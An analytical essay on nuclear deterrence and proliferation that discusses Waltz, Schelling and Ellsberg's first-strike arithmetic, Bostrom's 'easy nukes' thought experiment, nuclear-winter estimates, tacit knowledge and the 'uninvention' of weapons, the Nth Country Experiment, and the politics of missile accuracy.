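Waltz lists three requirements for a deterrent force besides destructive power. Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back. Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to warnings that may be false. And it must be impossible to set off by accident or without authority.

Deterrence also requires correct attribution, since a state that can't tell who attacked it doesn't know whom to punish. Waltz thinks that an anonymous attacker could never be sure of staying anonymous, and asks who would run the risk. That seems right for a government with a great deal to lose. But he also suggests that a nuclear-armed Libya would have to be cautious because another country might blame it for somebody else's attack. If that can happen, a state can also retaliate against the wrong country.

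Of the requirements, survival changes the incentives most, as a simple calculation shows. Peace counts as a loss of 0 and suffering a first strike as a loss of 100. If p is the chance that the rival is about to strike, waiting brings an average loss of 100p.

Suppose first that our strike would disarm the rival and leave us with a loss of 10. Waiting has an expected loss of 100p, so striking is better than waiting if p exceeds 10%. Now suppose that the weapons are just as destructive and the leaders just as ruthless, but much of the rival's force would survive our strike and retaliate, leaving us with a loss of 90. Striking is then better only if p exceeds 90%.

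Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". In these units it is a government's loss from striking first divided by its loss from being struck first. If both losses are 100, the threshold is 100% and striking first never leaves the government better off, even if it is certain that an attack is coming. Ellsberg recommended raising the threshold towards 100% by replacing exposed weapons with submarines and protected or mobile missiles.

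He also showed how extra weapons can weaken deterrence. The United States was then placing missiles in Europe that were slow to launch and easy to destroy. They would have added little to American retaliation after a Soviet surprise attack, but they would have made an American first strike more damaging. If they raised the Soviet loss from striking first from 40 to 42, and the loss from waiting too long from 100 to 140, the Soviet threshold for attacking would fall from 40% to 30%, making a Soviet attack more likely in a crisis.

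The calculation leaves a lot out. It allows only two choices, while real leaders can also disperse their forces or call the rival. It ignores deaths on the other side, though most leaders would count killing millions of people as a cost, which raises both thresholds. A false alarm could also persuade a leader that p is 95%. Even then, the gain from striking would be only 5 if the rival could still retaliate, compared with 85 if the strike disarmed the rival, so a leader with a secure force has far less reason to hurry.

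### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

So far we have treated p as fixed, but it depends on what the rival thinks we will do, which in turn depends on what it thinks we expect. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980, first published 1960) illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

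Suppose two rivals each have a threshold of 10%, meaning that each has reason to strike if it puts the chance of being attacked above that. An unexplained troop movement leads one of them to put the chance at 12%, so it now has reason to strike. The other can work this out, so its own estimate jumps to nearly 100%, and it has reason to strike first. With thresholds of 90%, the same 12% estimate would give neither side reason to strike, because each knows that the other would not act on it.

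Schelling wanted to know whether calm, rational players could fall into this trap. In his first model, each player has a fixed chance of attacking through madness or mistake, and both players know both chances. Peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. If both chances are below 50%, fear of the other player doesn't make either one more likely to attack. If either chance is above 50%, both players attack at once. Small fears don't gradually feed on each other in this model, though intuition suggests they would.

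It does appear when he adds warning systems. A government that grows more worried demands less evidence before it launches. This makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a flock of birds for one. Its rival then has more to fear from a mistaken launch, so it also demands less evidence. Each adjustment is sensible, but together they raise the risk for both sides.

Some of the resulting remedies look perverse. Schelling argued that a government might do well to pay for improvements to its enemy's warning system. He called a weapon that could kill only civilians "profoundly defensive" because, unlike an accurate missile aimed at other missiles, it gives its owner no reason to strike first. He also thought limits on missile numbers could be more stabilising if set high. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left over to retaliate, and each attacking missile has an even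 chance of destroying one on the ground. To leave the state with too few, an attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the state has 200, but more than 2,400 if it has 800.

### How the technology could have come out differently

Fission alone doesn't guarantee that deterrence works. Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario changes three technical facts: ballistic missile submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a much wider area, and missile launches are very hard to detect, so a government can't plan to fire while the attack is still on its way. Then a second-strike capability might have been impossible, and Bostrom thinks mutual fear could easily have led to all-out war.

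The history he cites gives this some support. Until both superpowers had reasonably secure retaliatory forces, American war plans leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis. The alternatives to submarines all had drawbacks. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely. Large numbers of missiles in hardened silos could survive an attack but could also threaten the other side's forces. The Soviet Union did not deploy road-mobile long-range missiles until 1985.

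So the peaceful effect of the bomb depends partly on how hard submarines are to find, which has nothing to do with how the bomb works. Even in Bostrom's scenario, striking first might harm the attacker more than it seemed. War planners of the time largely ignored nuclear winter, the possibility that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and ruin harvests. If a disarming strike brought famine to the attacker, its loss would be far greater than 10.

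### Organisations and their weapons

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their later book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, accepts that a state may have every reason to keep its weapons safe and ready for retaliation, but he doubts that the organisations in charge of them will act in the state's interests. Officers may favour a preventive war while their country still has the advantage. An armed service may spend its budget on the aircraft it likes and neglect to protect its missiles. Routines that work in peacetime may combine badly in a crisis. Each of these failures would leave one of Waltz's requirements unmet.

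Waltz had already answered some of these objections. He wrote that soldiers are often more cautious than civilians because they dislike uncertainty and nobody knows what a nuclear battlefield would be like. He argued that every nuclear power had at first had crude forces and had kept control of them, and that even a poor country could hide ten real weapons among ten dummies.

The argument that nuclear weapons prevent their own use is weaker for accidents than for deliberate attacks. Large organisations can fail to avoid accidents even when they have strong incentives to do so, as happens in airlines and hospitals. Schelling, a leading deterrence theorist, called even a well-led government an imperfect decision system, especially in crises. What it does may depend on who happens to be in the room, which studies are complete, and how a subordinate uses delegated authority.

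Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post about the debate, called it an unfair fight because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. This is the cumulative-risk argument, but the event that proved Sagan right need not be a global catastrophe. Waltz expected that if a small nuclear state did use its weapons, the great powers would probably stay out and the world would not end.

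### Small wars under the nuclear threat

If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, both may feel safer starting a smaller one. Glenn Snyder described this in 1965, and it became known as the stability-instability paradox. Jervis lists some awkward cases. The Soviet Union and China fought on their border when both had nuclear weapons, and in 1973 Syria nearly drove Israel off the Golan Heights, though Israel was by then widely believed to have them too.

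India and Pakistan worry people most. In an essay for Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*, a retrospective on Jervis's theory, Nina Tannenwald notes the argument that Pakistan became more provocative over the disputed territory of Kashmir after its 1998 nuclear tests. Others reply that Pakistan has gained nothing there. The February 2019 crisis suggested to her that both governments were adopting deliberate escalation as a strategy, which should be rare between nuclear powers. In May 2025 the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for several days.

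Waltz's answer is that nuclear states fight only where little is at stake, and stop before they threaten anything vital. So far they have stopped, because the fighting could escalate. If leaders were sure that a border war could never turn nuclear, nuclear weapons would do nothing to prevent border wars. Schelling called this mechanism "the threat that leaves something to chance". It requires leaders to believe there is a real risk of losing control, and it's hard to see how they could keep believing that for centuries if the risk were zero. The theory that explains why the hazard is low therefore also gives us reason to expect that some hazard will remain.

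Waltz also thought that if a conventional war went badly, a few small warheads might shock both sides into stopping. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review, describes the resulting world as one of safety nets beneath safety nets. There is no evidence about whether a few small strikes would stop a war. Gavin recounts a 1961 memo in which Schelling advised President Kennedy that any nuclear strike over Berlin should aim to signal resolve, and that destroying the target was incidental. Gavin worries that Soviet leaders might have mistaken the signal for the start of a general attack and fired everything they had.

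### Leaders who don't accept the theory

Tannenwald credits Jervis's theory with one large success, since the Cold War never became a direct war between the superpowers. Much of the rest of the theory has fared badly. If leaders had believed that a secure retaliatory force made them safe, they would have settled for small arsenals and stopped competing. Instead, the United States kept planning to destroy enemy weapons, pursued missile defence, and in 2002 left the treaty limiting such defences. She finds that nuclear-armed states show little confidence in their own deterrents, even against much weaker opponents.

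Jervis's explanation was "conventionalization," meaning that officials still think about nuclear weapons with ideas from before they existed. Vulnerability is psychologically hard to accept, and a useless advantage can come to matter if the other side thinks it matters. This explanation preserves his account of what leaders *ought* to conclude from the technology, but it weakens any claim that the technology determines what they do. If beliefs determine whether a government accepts its vulnerability or spends decades trying to escape it, restraint depends on people as well as on the technology.

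### Whether retaliatory forces can stay hidden

The attempts at escape might also succeed. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that the technical basis of the nuclear revolution is wearing away. States protect their weapons mainly by hardening or hiding them. Greater accuracy defeats hardening, since a concrete silo offers little protection against a warhead that lands almost on top of it. Better sensors, and computers that can sift the data they collect, make weapons harder to hide.

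Defenders of Jervis can answer that an attacker must destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, wherever they are. Waltz recalls that in 1962 the American air force promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee all of them. A single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. As far as is publicly known, no navy can follow all of a major rival's submarines at once, and an attacker has to find mobile land missiles again every time they move.

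The first-strike calculation suggests that this reply works better in calm times than in a crisis. Suppose an attacker is 90% confident of a disarming strike, and expects to lose 10 if it succeeds and 90 if the rival retaliates. The average loss from striking is 18. That is much worse than waiting in an ordinary year, when p is 1% or less, but better than waiting in a crisis where p has reached 25%. So even imperfect sensors can be dangerous. A government that only fears its forces are visible may disperse them hurriedly or prepare to launch on warning, and either step would alarm its rival.

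### Three large nuclear powers

Most of this reasoning assumes two rivals. China, which for decades kept a small arsenal, now has several hundred warheads and is adding more, so the United States and Russia may soon face a third large force. Waltz thought additional nuclear powers complicate an attacker's plans and so strengthen deterrence, although he also thought a world with two great powers was more peaceful than one with several. But Schelling thought a state that has to watch for attacks from a third power is less willing to relax its warning system to accommodate the second, and that a third power might deliberately provoke a war between the other two with an attack they could not trace.

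An extension of Schelling's missile arithmetic shows the combined effect of a third power and better accuracy. In this example, three states each have 800 single-warhead missiles in fixed silos, and each needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. Every attacker fires its whole force, one missile at each of its target's silos.

| Chance that each attacking missile destroys its target | Survivors after an attack by one rival | Survivors after an attack by both rivals |
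|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 200 |
| 80% | 160 | 32 |

The victim is left with fewer than 100 weapons only if there are two attackers and their missiles are highly accurate. This is unlikely, since the two attackers would have emptied their silos and would have to trust each other afterwards. Submarines and mobile missiles would add to the number of surviving weapons in every case.

A larger problem arises if governments want arsenals equal to their rivals' rather than just enough weapons that would survive an attack. Three states cannot each match the combined forces of the other two. By Waltz's reasoning none of them has to, because a state that can still destroy a few cities after the worst attack is already safe from deliberate attack. But if leaders insist on matching their rivals, as they did for much of the Cold War, there is no number of weapons at which all three could stop building.

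## The case that physics and engineering decide the outcome

The outcome may depend less on how wisely people act than on physical facts and engineering details. Forecasters of catastrophe and deterrence theorists both assume that only governments can make nuclear weapons. When Waltz argued that a slow spread of the bomb would be safe, he meant a spread to states, which have cities to lose. His argument wouldn't apply if thousands of individuals could each build a bomb at home. They can't because of the properties of uranium, which nobody chose or understood until the late 1930s.

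### Why a bomb needs an industry

A chain reaction grows only if k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is more than one. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions dwindle to about five after fifty generations. If k is 1, the reaction runs steadily, as it does in a power station. If k is 2, a single fission leads to about 10^24 in the eightieth generation, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

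The value of k depends on what happens to the neutrons. Some escape through the surface, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two forms (isotopes) that differ slightly in mass. Uranium-235 splits readily, but only the most energetic neutrons can split uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. As a result, k stays below 1 in a lump of natural uranium of any size, so mined uranium is not enough to make a bomb.

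One way around this is enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using a mass difference of just over 1%. Each step separates them only slightly, so the plant has to repeat it many times. The other way is to build a reactor, in which some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it, but the used fuel is so radioactive that they have to work by remote control behind thick shielding.

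Both routes are expensive. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, had spent roughly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80% of that went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that made fissile material, and about 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that 45,000 people worked on the Hanford reactors at the peak of construction.

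The barrier to cheap nuclear weapons is that nobody knows an inexpensive way to turn electricity into a nuclear explosion. The energy itself would cost little. Nielsen calculates that the electrical equivalent of a thousand tonnes of TNT would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. If there were a cheap way to convert it, a bomb the size of Hiroshima's would cost less than many houses.

### Easy nukes

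Bostrom asks what would have happened if there had been an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion. He begins with a real event. On 12 September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom then imagines that Szilard also realised that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

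Szilard would want to keep this secret, but other physicists would be close to the same idea. Few would agree to stop publishing unless he told them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The real Szilard faced a milder version of this problem in 1939, when he asked colleagues to withhold results on chain reactions and a team in Paris published anyway.

Suppose that Szilard then gets Albert Einstein to help him warn President Roosevelt, as he did in reality. The government might try to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. It couldn't give the public or the courts the real reason, so the ban would face enormous legal and political opposition. If the ban survived, universities would have to close their physics departments and dismiss staff and students, who would wonder what the secret was. Some would work it out. Some of those people would show off by telling friends,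 and one who opposed the ban might publish the secret to prove that the ban was futile. Laboratory employees would let things slip, and spies would pass them on. Even if no American ever talked, foreign scientists would discover the same thing independently.

The other option is to control the ingredients. Few people would accept a ban on glass, metal or electricity in advance, though they might after several cities had been destroyed. Metal is too basic to civilisation to eliminate. The authorities could stop glass production and confiscate windows, but broken glass would remain for decades, and people would hide batteries before the police came. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and a few who were just curious would be blowing up cities. The survivors would leave the cities and live without electricity or glass, under constant surveillance and police raids, and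 anyone caught with banned materials would be executed on the spot.

Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons, until society is so reduced that nobody can build a bomb from what is left. But people would remember how to build one, and the danwould return as soon as someone relearned how to make sheet glass and generators. If they forgot, nuclear physicists would eventually rediscover the method.

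Secrecy fails if any one of many people talks or any foreign laboratory repeats the discovery, so the length of this scenario makes it more probable, whereas long scenarios are usually improbable because every step has to go right. The least certain part is how many people would want to destroy a city, but with billions of people and a cheap enough bomb, a tiny proportion would be enough.

### What the thought experiment proves

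Bostrom imagines a world with the same human motives and rival governments, but where nuclear bombs are easy to make, and civilisation is wrecked. By the test of necessity and contingency, civilisation's survival since 1945 therefore depended on bombs being hard to make. This difficulty was not the result of wise policy. Nobody chose it, and in 1933 Rutherford and Szilard were both still guessing about whether nuclear energy could be harnessed. Governments could later control fissile material only because it was scarce and hard to make.

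One objection concerns cotenability, the rule that a counterfactual change must fit with everything else we keep. If a battery, some metal and some glass could produce a nuclear explosion, a Victorian experimenter would surely have found out by accident. Nielsen considers a general form of this argument, that anything so easy would already have happened. He thinks it works only up to a point, because matter can be arranged in so many ways that almost none of them occur by accident, whereas someone who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous one. So Bostrom's recipe may be too simple to have escaped notice, but a slightly more elaborate one could have been missed.

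Nielsen gives another example, a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and a surface covered in grains of magnesium. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium can burn in it, and a hot enough spark could start a fire that consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants would need advanced chemistry to discover the danger, and anyone who knew that chemistry would also know how to start the fire.

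Bombs would also be harder to make if natural uranium contained less uranium-235. Uranium-235 decays about six times faster than uranium-238, so its share has been falling throughout the Earth's history. Two billion years ago it was between 3 and 4%, high enough for a natural reactor to run in what is now Gabon. Three billion years from now it will be less than 0.1%. A civilisation that discovered fission then would find enrichment far harder and couldn't run a reactor on natural uranium. It might never get a bomb, even if its governments were as quarrelsome as ours.

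None of this applies to a war between states that already have arsenals. The difficulty of getting fissile material affects who can take part in a nuclear war and how soon, but once several rivals have the material, the danger depends on deterrence, politics and accidents.

### When nature surprised the designers

The physicists who designed the first nuclear weapons were unusually able, but they still got some important things wrong. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors emitted many more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied from laboratory machines, so the weapon they had planned would have fizzled. According to MacKenzie, Los Alamos abandoned the design that July, and colleagues had to talk J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director, out of resigning. The laboratory found another design that worked, but if there hadn't been one, no later state could have built a plutonium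 weapon either.

In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the air. Calculations at the time indicated that it wouldn't. In August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave a fuller argument in a Los Alamos report, LA-602. For the fire to spread, fusion between nitrogen nuclei would have to release energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Even on what they considered extravagant assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, the losses were always greater.

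"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" found that the safety margin narrowed as the assumed temperature rose. The ratio of energy losses to gains fell to only about 1.6 at the highest temperature considered, though no bomb then under consideration could heat the air nearly that much. The paper's summary called a chain reaction in air impossible, but its conclusion called further work highly desirable because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

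The Castle Bravo test of 1954 yielded 2.5 times as much as predicted, an error larger than that smallest margin. The comparison is a little unfair, since the margin was much wider at temperatures a real bomb could reach. But the designers in 1954 had several more years of experience, and the yield was still nearly double the top of their stated range, so they had been overconfident. According to Bostrom, the form of lithium they had expected to be inert contributed more energy than the form they had counted on. Fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

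Bostrom also asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if careful calculation had left a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might well have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first and that Hitler might accept a 1% risk. That fear would have been mistaken, since Germany had decided against a full-scale bomb programme by early 1942. A physical danger and a false belief about a rival could together have ended all life on Earth, though neither would have been enough alone.

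### How much smoke goes up

Physical details also affect how many people a nuclear war would kill. Burning cities produce soot. Rain washes most of it out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that rises into the stratosphere, above the weather, can block sunlight for years and cause a nuclear winter.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in 2022 by feeding different amounts of soot into models of climate, crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes in the stratosphere, about 255 million people would lack food by the end of the second year. The number rose to about 930 million with 16 million tonnes, 1.4 billion with 27 million, and more than 5 billion with the 150 million tonnes they assigned to an all-out war between the United States and Russia. On these figures, reaching Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation would take between 16 and 27 million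 tonnes. Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food, which is plausible in such a crisis but makes the toll higher.

The amount of soot is in dispute. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cool the climate much. Critics, including some who had predicted severe cooling, replied that the modelled fires had too little fuel. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the US National Academies traced the effects from the weapons to fires, smoke, climate and food, and found large gaps in what is known about these steps. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027 on the effects of nuclear war.

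Two nuclear wars with the same targets and decisions could differ by billions of deaths, depending on how much of a modern city burns and how high the smoke rises. Any claim that nuclear war would or wouldn't end civilisation therefore depends partly on a claim about smoke that nobody can test at full scale.

### Whether the bomb could be uninvented

The Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disputed the common view that nuclear weapons are permanent because we can't forget how to make them. They argued that much of the skill involved is tacit knowledge, which people pass on through practice and can't fully write down. Their standard example is riding a bicycle. If design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented in an "important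 (though qualified) sense". Anyone who wanted them back would have to do much of the inventing again.

Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly underestimated the job. As MacKenzie recounts, the physicist Eugene Wigner told Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos, because the rest would be easy once the fissile material was available. Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, and most of them were needed to solve practical problems that hadn't shown up in the theory.

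Later programmes knew that a bomb was possible, and several had a lot of help. MacKenzie's histories suggest that these advantages saved them less time than one might expect.

| Programme | Help from an earlier programme | Time to first test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb | About 4 years |
| Britain | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | About 5 years |
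| France | Scientists who had worked on wartime fissile material, but not on weapon design | About 6 years |
| China | A reactor and training from the Soviet Union, but little about weapon design | About 9 years |

The Soviet and British teams set out to copy the American bomb, but both took longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. The British had expected their whole atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 their programme had more than 5,000. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

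This comparison doesn't isolate the design work, because all four states also had to produce fissile material, and the Soviet Union did so in a country wrecked by war. MacKenzie acknowledges that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. A better case is Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which could draw on the existing American stock of fissile material. Michael Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, reports that Livermore's designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, and that their first two tests still failed, one of them leaving the tower that held the device standing. This isn't a clean experiment either, because Livermore was deliberately trying something new.

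MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers said their computer programs, some with up to a million lines of code, left out important physics, so they also relied on judgement formed by working with older colleagues and watching tests. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual yield came within 25% of it. Dennis says it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the United States had only about fifty capable designers at the height of the Cold War.

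Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the need for judgement was an argument against a ban, so they had a reason to stress it. MacKenzie acknowledges this and replies that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the computer specialists, who might have wanted to defend their programs, denied the role of tacit knowledge. His reply makes the designers' account more credible, but most of these people had worked on sophisticated modern weapons. A government satisfied with a crude weapon might need much less judgement.

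In the 2000s, the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish an old warhead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had lost the knowledge of how to make it, because it had kept few records in the 1980s and nearly all the experts had retired or left. The agency succeeded in recreating the material, but this took years and tens of millions of dollars. This small, accidental uninvention fits MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that lost skills make rebuilding slow and costly but still possible.

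Mackenzie and Spinardi qualify their claim about the difficulty of rebuilding the bomb. Rebuilders would have the large advantage of knowing that a bomb works, whereas until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that one was feasible enough to justify the expense. Some of the skills also exist in the civilian nuclear industry and in conventional weapons work, and a short cut to a crude device might avoid much of the difficulty. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, adds that making disarmament permanent is ultimately a political problem.

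Even if losing tacit knowledge only slowed reinvention, the delay could matter a great deal, because others might notice the effort in time. MacKenzie compares tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down and may steady an unstable situation. But the same delay is a problem for people who hope that disarmed states could deter each other with the ability to rearm quickly. Foreign Policy in Focus's *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* quotes former American official Christopher Ford's warning that weapons design can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". If one state lost the knowledge faster than another, the balance between them could fail just when they needed it.

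Nick Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, turns the argument into a framework for disarmament. He treats a nuclear arsenal as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings. To make disarmament hard to reverse, a state would have to take apart the whole system, let the tacit knowledge fade, and change how people talk about nuclear weapons and how it governs what remains. In this framework, irreversibility is a matter of degree, which seems more useful than asking whether anyone can forget nuclear physics. But it also means governments would have to keep choosing uninvention for decades.

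### Three physicists and a library

The best-known evidence against the importance of tacit knowledge is the Nth Country Experiment. In 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. A third joined a year later. The weapon needed a "militarily significant" yield that would let a small country affect its relations with others. Managers kept the physicists away from the laboratory's experts and made them communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give them hints. By April 1967 they had a final design, which they thought credible without a test.

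They had to wait to learn whether their design would have worked. One of them later recalled that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. People often cite the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, thinks this is unwarranted and perhaps misleading. Censors have removed nearly all of the laboratory's evaluation from the published report. In a critique that remains, two Livermore scientists say that their own calculations disagreed with the young physicists' figures and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein claims only that the public record contains no good evidence that the design would have worked, not that it would have failed. He guesses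 that its yield would have been a few thousand tonnes of TNT at most, if it had worked at all.

The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, has since published documents that make success look somewhat more likely. Frank called the experiment a success in a briefing, and a State Department notice said that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". But these are officials' summaries, and their technical basis is still secret.

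Even a complete success would only partly contradict MacKenzie and Spinardi. The physicists produced a design on paper, and nobody had to make or assemble the parts. Frank said the three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have managed it. He also argued that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts but that understanding is much harder to transfer. The experiment's support staff estimated the cost of a small country's programme and found that the major expense was the plutonium, with about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them. So even if design was easier than MacKenzie and Spinardi believe, a small country would still have had to pay for plants to produce plutonium.

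### Barriers that wear down

The main objection to relying on physics and engineering is that technical barriers tend to get lower. In August 1945, everyone learned at once that a bomb was possible. Britain's test in 1952 persuaded some in France that a country didn't have to be a superpower to build one, and China's in 1964 showed that a country didn't have to be highly industrialised. Machines that anyone can buy also take over work that once required skill. Dennis gives the example of a method of copying DNA that at first only certain gifted technicians could make work, and that is now routine because a commercial machine does the difficult part.

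Iraq's nuclear programme began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money and bought a great deal of specialised equipment from Western companies, but it still had no bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. MacKenzie attributes this largely to a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid had also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied its plutonium. The equipment helped, but Iraq's engineers still had to learn how to use it.

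Enrichment has become easier since the 1940s. The gas centrifuge needs far less electricity than the main wartime process and a much smaller plant, so it costs less and is harder to detect. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took centrifuge designs from the Dutch company where he worked in the 1970s and used them to start Pakistan's enrichment programme. He then built a network of suppliers that sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. This was a serious failure of the technical barrier, since a state could now buy much of what earlier ones had to develop. But although Khan reportedly promised Libya a complete system, Libya never got a working plant and gave up the programme in 2003.

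Iran got much further. *Learning to build the bomb* (Alisa Carrigan, 2007) reports that many of its early centrifuges destroyed themselves for reasons its engineers couldn't explain. They found the cause by trial and error, and Carrigan thinks they probably lost weeks. This supports Dennis's view that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but probably won't stop it. Carrigan also found that successful nuclear states rarely hire foreign weapons experts. They send their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear work, then bring them home. So the mass movement of unemployed Soviet weapons scientists to hostile states that Western governments feared in the 1990s never happened. But Russia was training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers as late as 2003.

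Newer methods may lower the barrier again. Bostrom lists laser isotope separation, which uses lasers to enrich uranium, among the technologies that researchers should not work on. If it became cheap and compact, more states could enrich uranium in secret. It is less clear that individuals could, since they would still need the uranium, the equipment and considerable skill. The "easy nukes" scenario requires the whole process to become trivial. After eighty years of progress, building a bomb is within reach of determined states with moderate resources but still far beyond an individual.

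Building a bomb takes several kilograms of fissile material, and no improvement in centrifuges or lasers can remove that barrier. Engineering can lower the cost of making the material, which has already fallen and will probably fall further. That cost doesn't matter to someone who steals the material or buys it illegally. The world now has well over a thousand tonnes of highly enriched uranium, and MacKenzie could not rule out that a group with stolen material might build a crude weapon. The people who guard the stocks offer much more protection against that danger than the physics of uranium does.

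## The case that political choices decide the outcome

By August 1945 physicists had shown that a bomb was possible and that building one required an industry. Those facts did not determine who would own the plants, how accurate the missiles would be, or whether generals would treat a small nuclear shell as ordinary artillery. People who stress political choice argue that the same weapon could have led to several outcomes. In one, a United Nations agency owns every uranium mine and no state has a bomb. In another, the United States attacks the Soviet Union before it can build one. In a third, armies use nuclear weapons in most wars.

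Anyone who defends this view has to show that the people with the power to decide could realistically have chosen differently, and that the other choice would have changed the result for long enough to matter. An old proposal in an archive shows only that somebody thought of an alternative.

### Why missiles became so accurate

Early American ballistic missiles were accurate enough only to threaten cities, while later ones could threaten missile silos. *Inventing Accuracy* (MacKenzie, 1990), which draws on 140 interviews with guidance engineers, officers and defence officials, attributes the change to organisations that wanted it, rather than to engineers routinely improving things. Guidance laboratories had better instruments to offer, the air force wanted to attack military targets, and the navy, at first content to aim its submarine missiles at cities, eventually wanted to attack military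 targets too.

Airliners used the same basic technology as missiles, inertial navigation, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers track a vehicle's position without any outside signal. Airlines were satisfied with an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight, so for decades manufacturers concentrated on making the instruments cheaper and more reliable rather than more accurate.

Since accurate missiles make striking first more tempting, a decision about guidance budgets could raise the danger in a crisis twenty years later.

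MacKenzie's evidence is weaker on whether a different choice was possible. The United States and the Soviet Union had very different political systems, yet both developed accurate missiles. He concludes that neither ever accepted deterrence as the public understands it. If each government wanted to be able to destroy the other's weapons, a reluctant navy or laboratory would probably have only delayed accurate missiles.

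Belief in inevitability may have added to the pressure. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that even if this belief is false, it has real consequences when influential people hold it. An official who is sure the other side will soon have accurate missiles has a reason to fund them for his own side.

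### Whether the bomb requires its own politics

The political theorist Langdon Winner thinks the bomb leaves less room for choice. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" he distinguishes technologies that merely suit a certain political order from those that require one, and puts the bomb in the second group. He argues that it is so lethal that a state must control it through a rigid, centralised chain of command, closed to any influence that might make the chain unpredictable. In his view, even a democracy needs an authoritarian organisation to manage its bombs, and must then try to stop authoritarian habits from spreading to the rest of its politics.

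All nine nuclear-armed states keep their weapons under central command and in great secrecy, so Winner seems to be right about the general pattern, but the details of control vary. In 1946 Congress put the American programme under a civilian commission, against the wishes of the military. President Eisenhower later authorised some commanders to fire in certain emergencies without asking him. A British submarine crew carries a sealed letter from the prime minister and can launch without a code from London.

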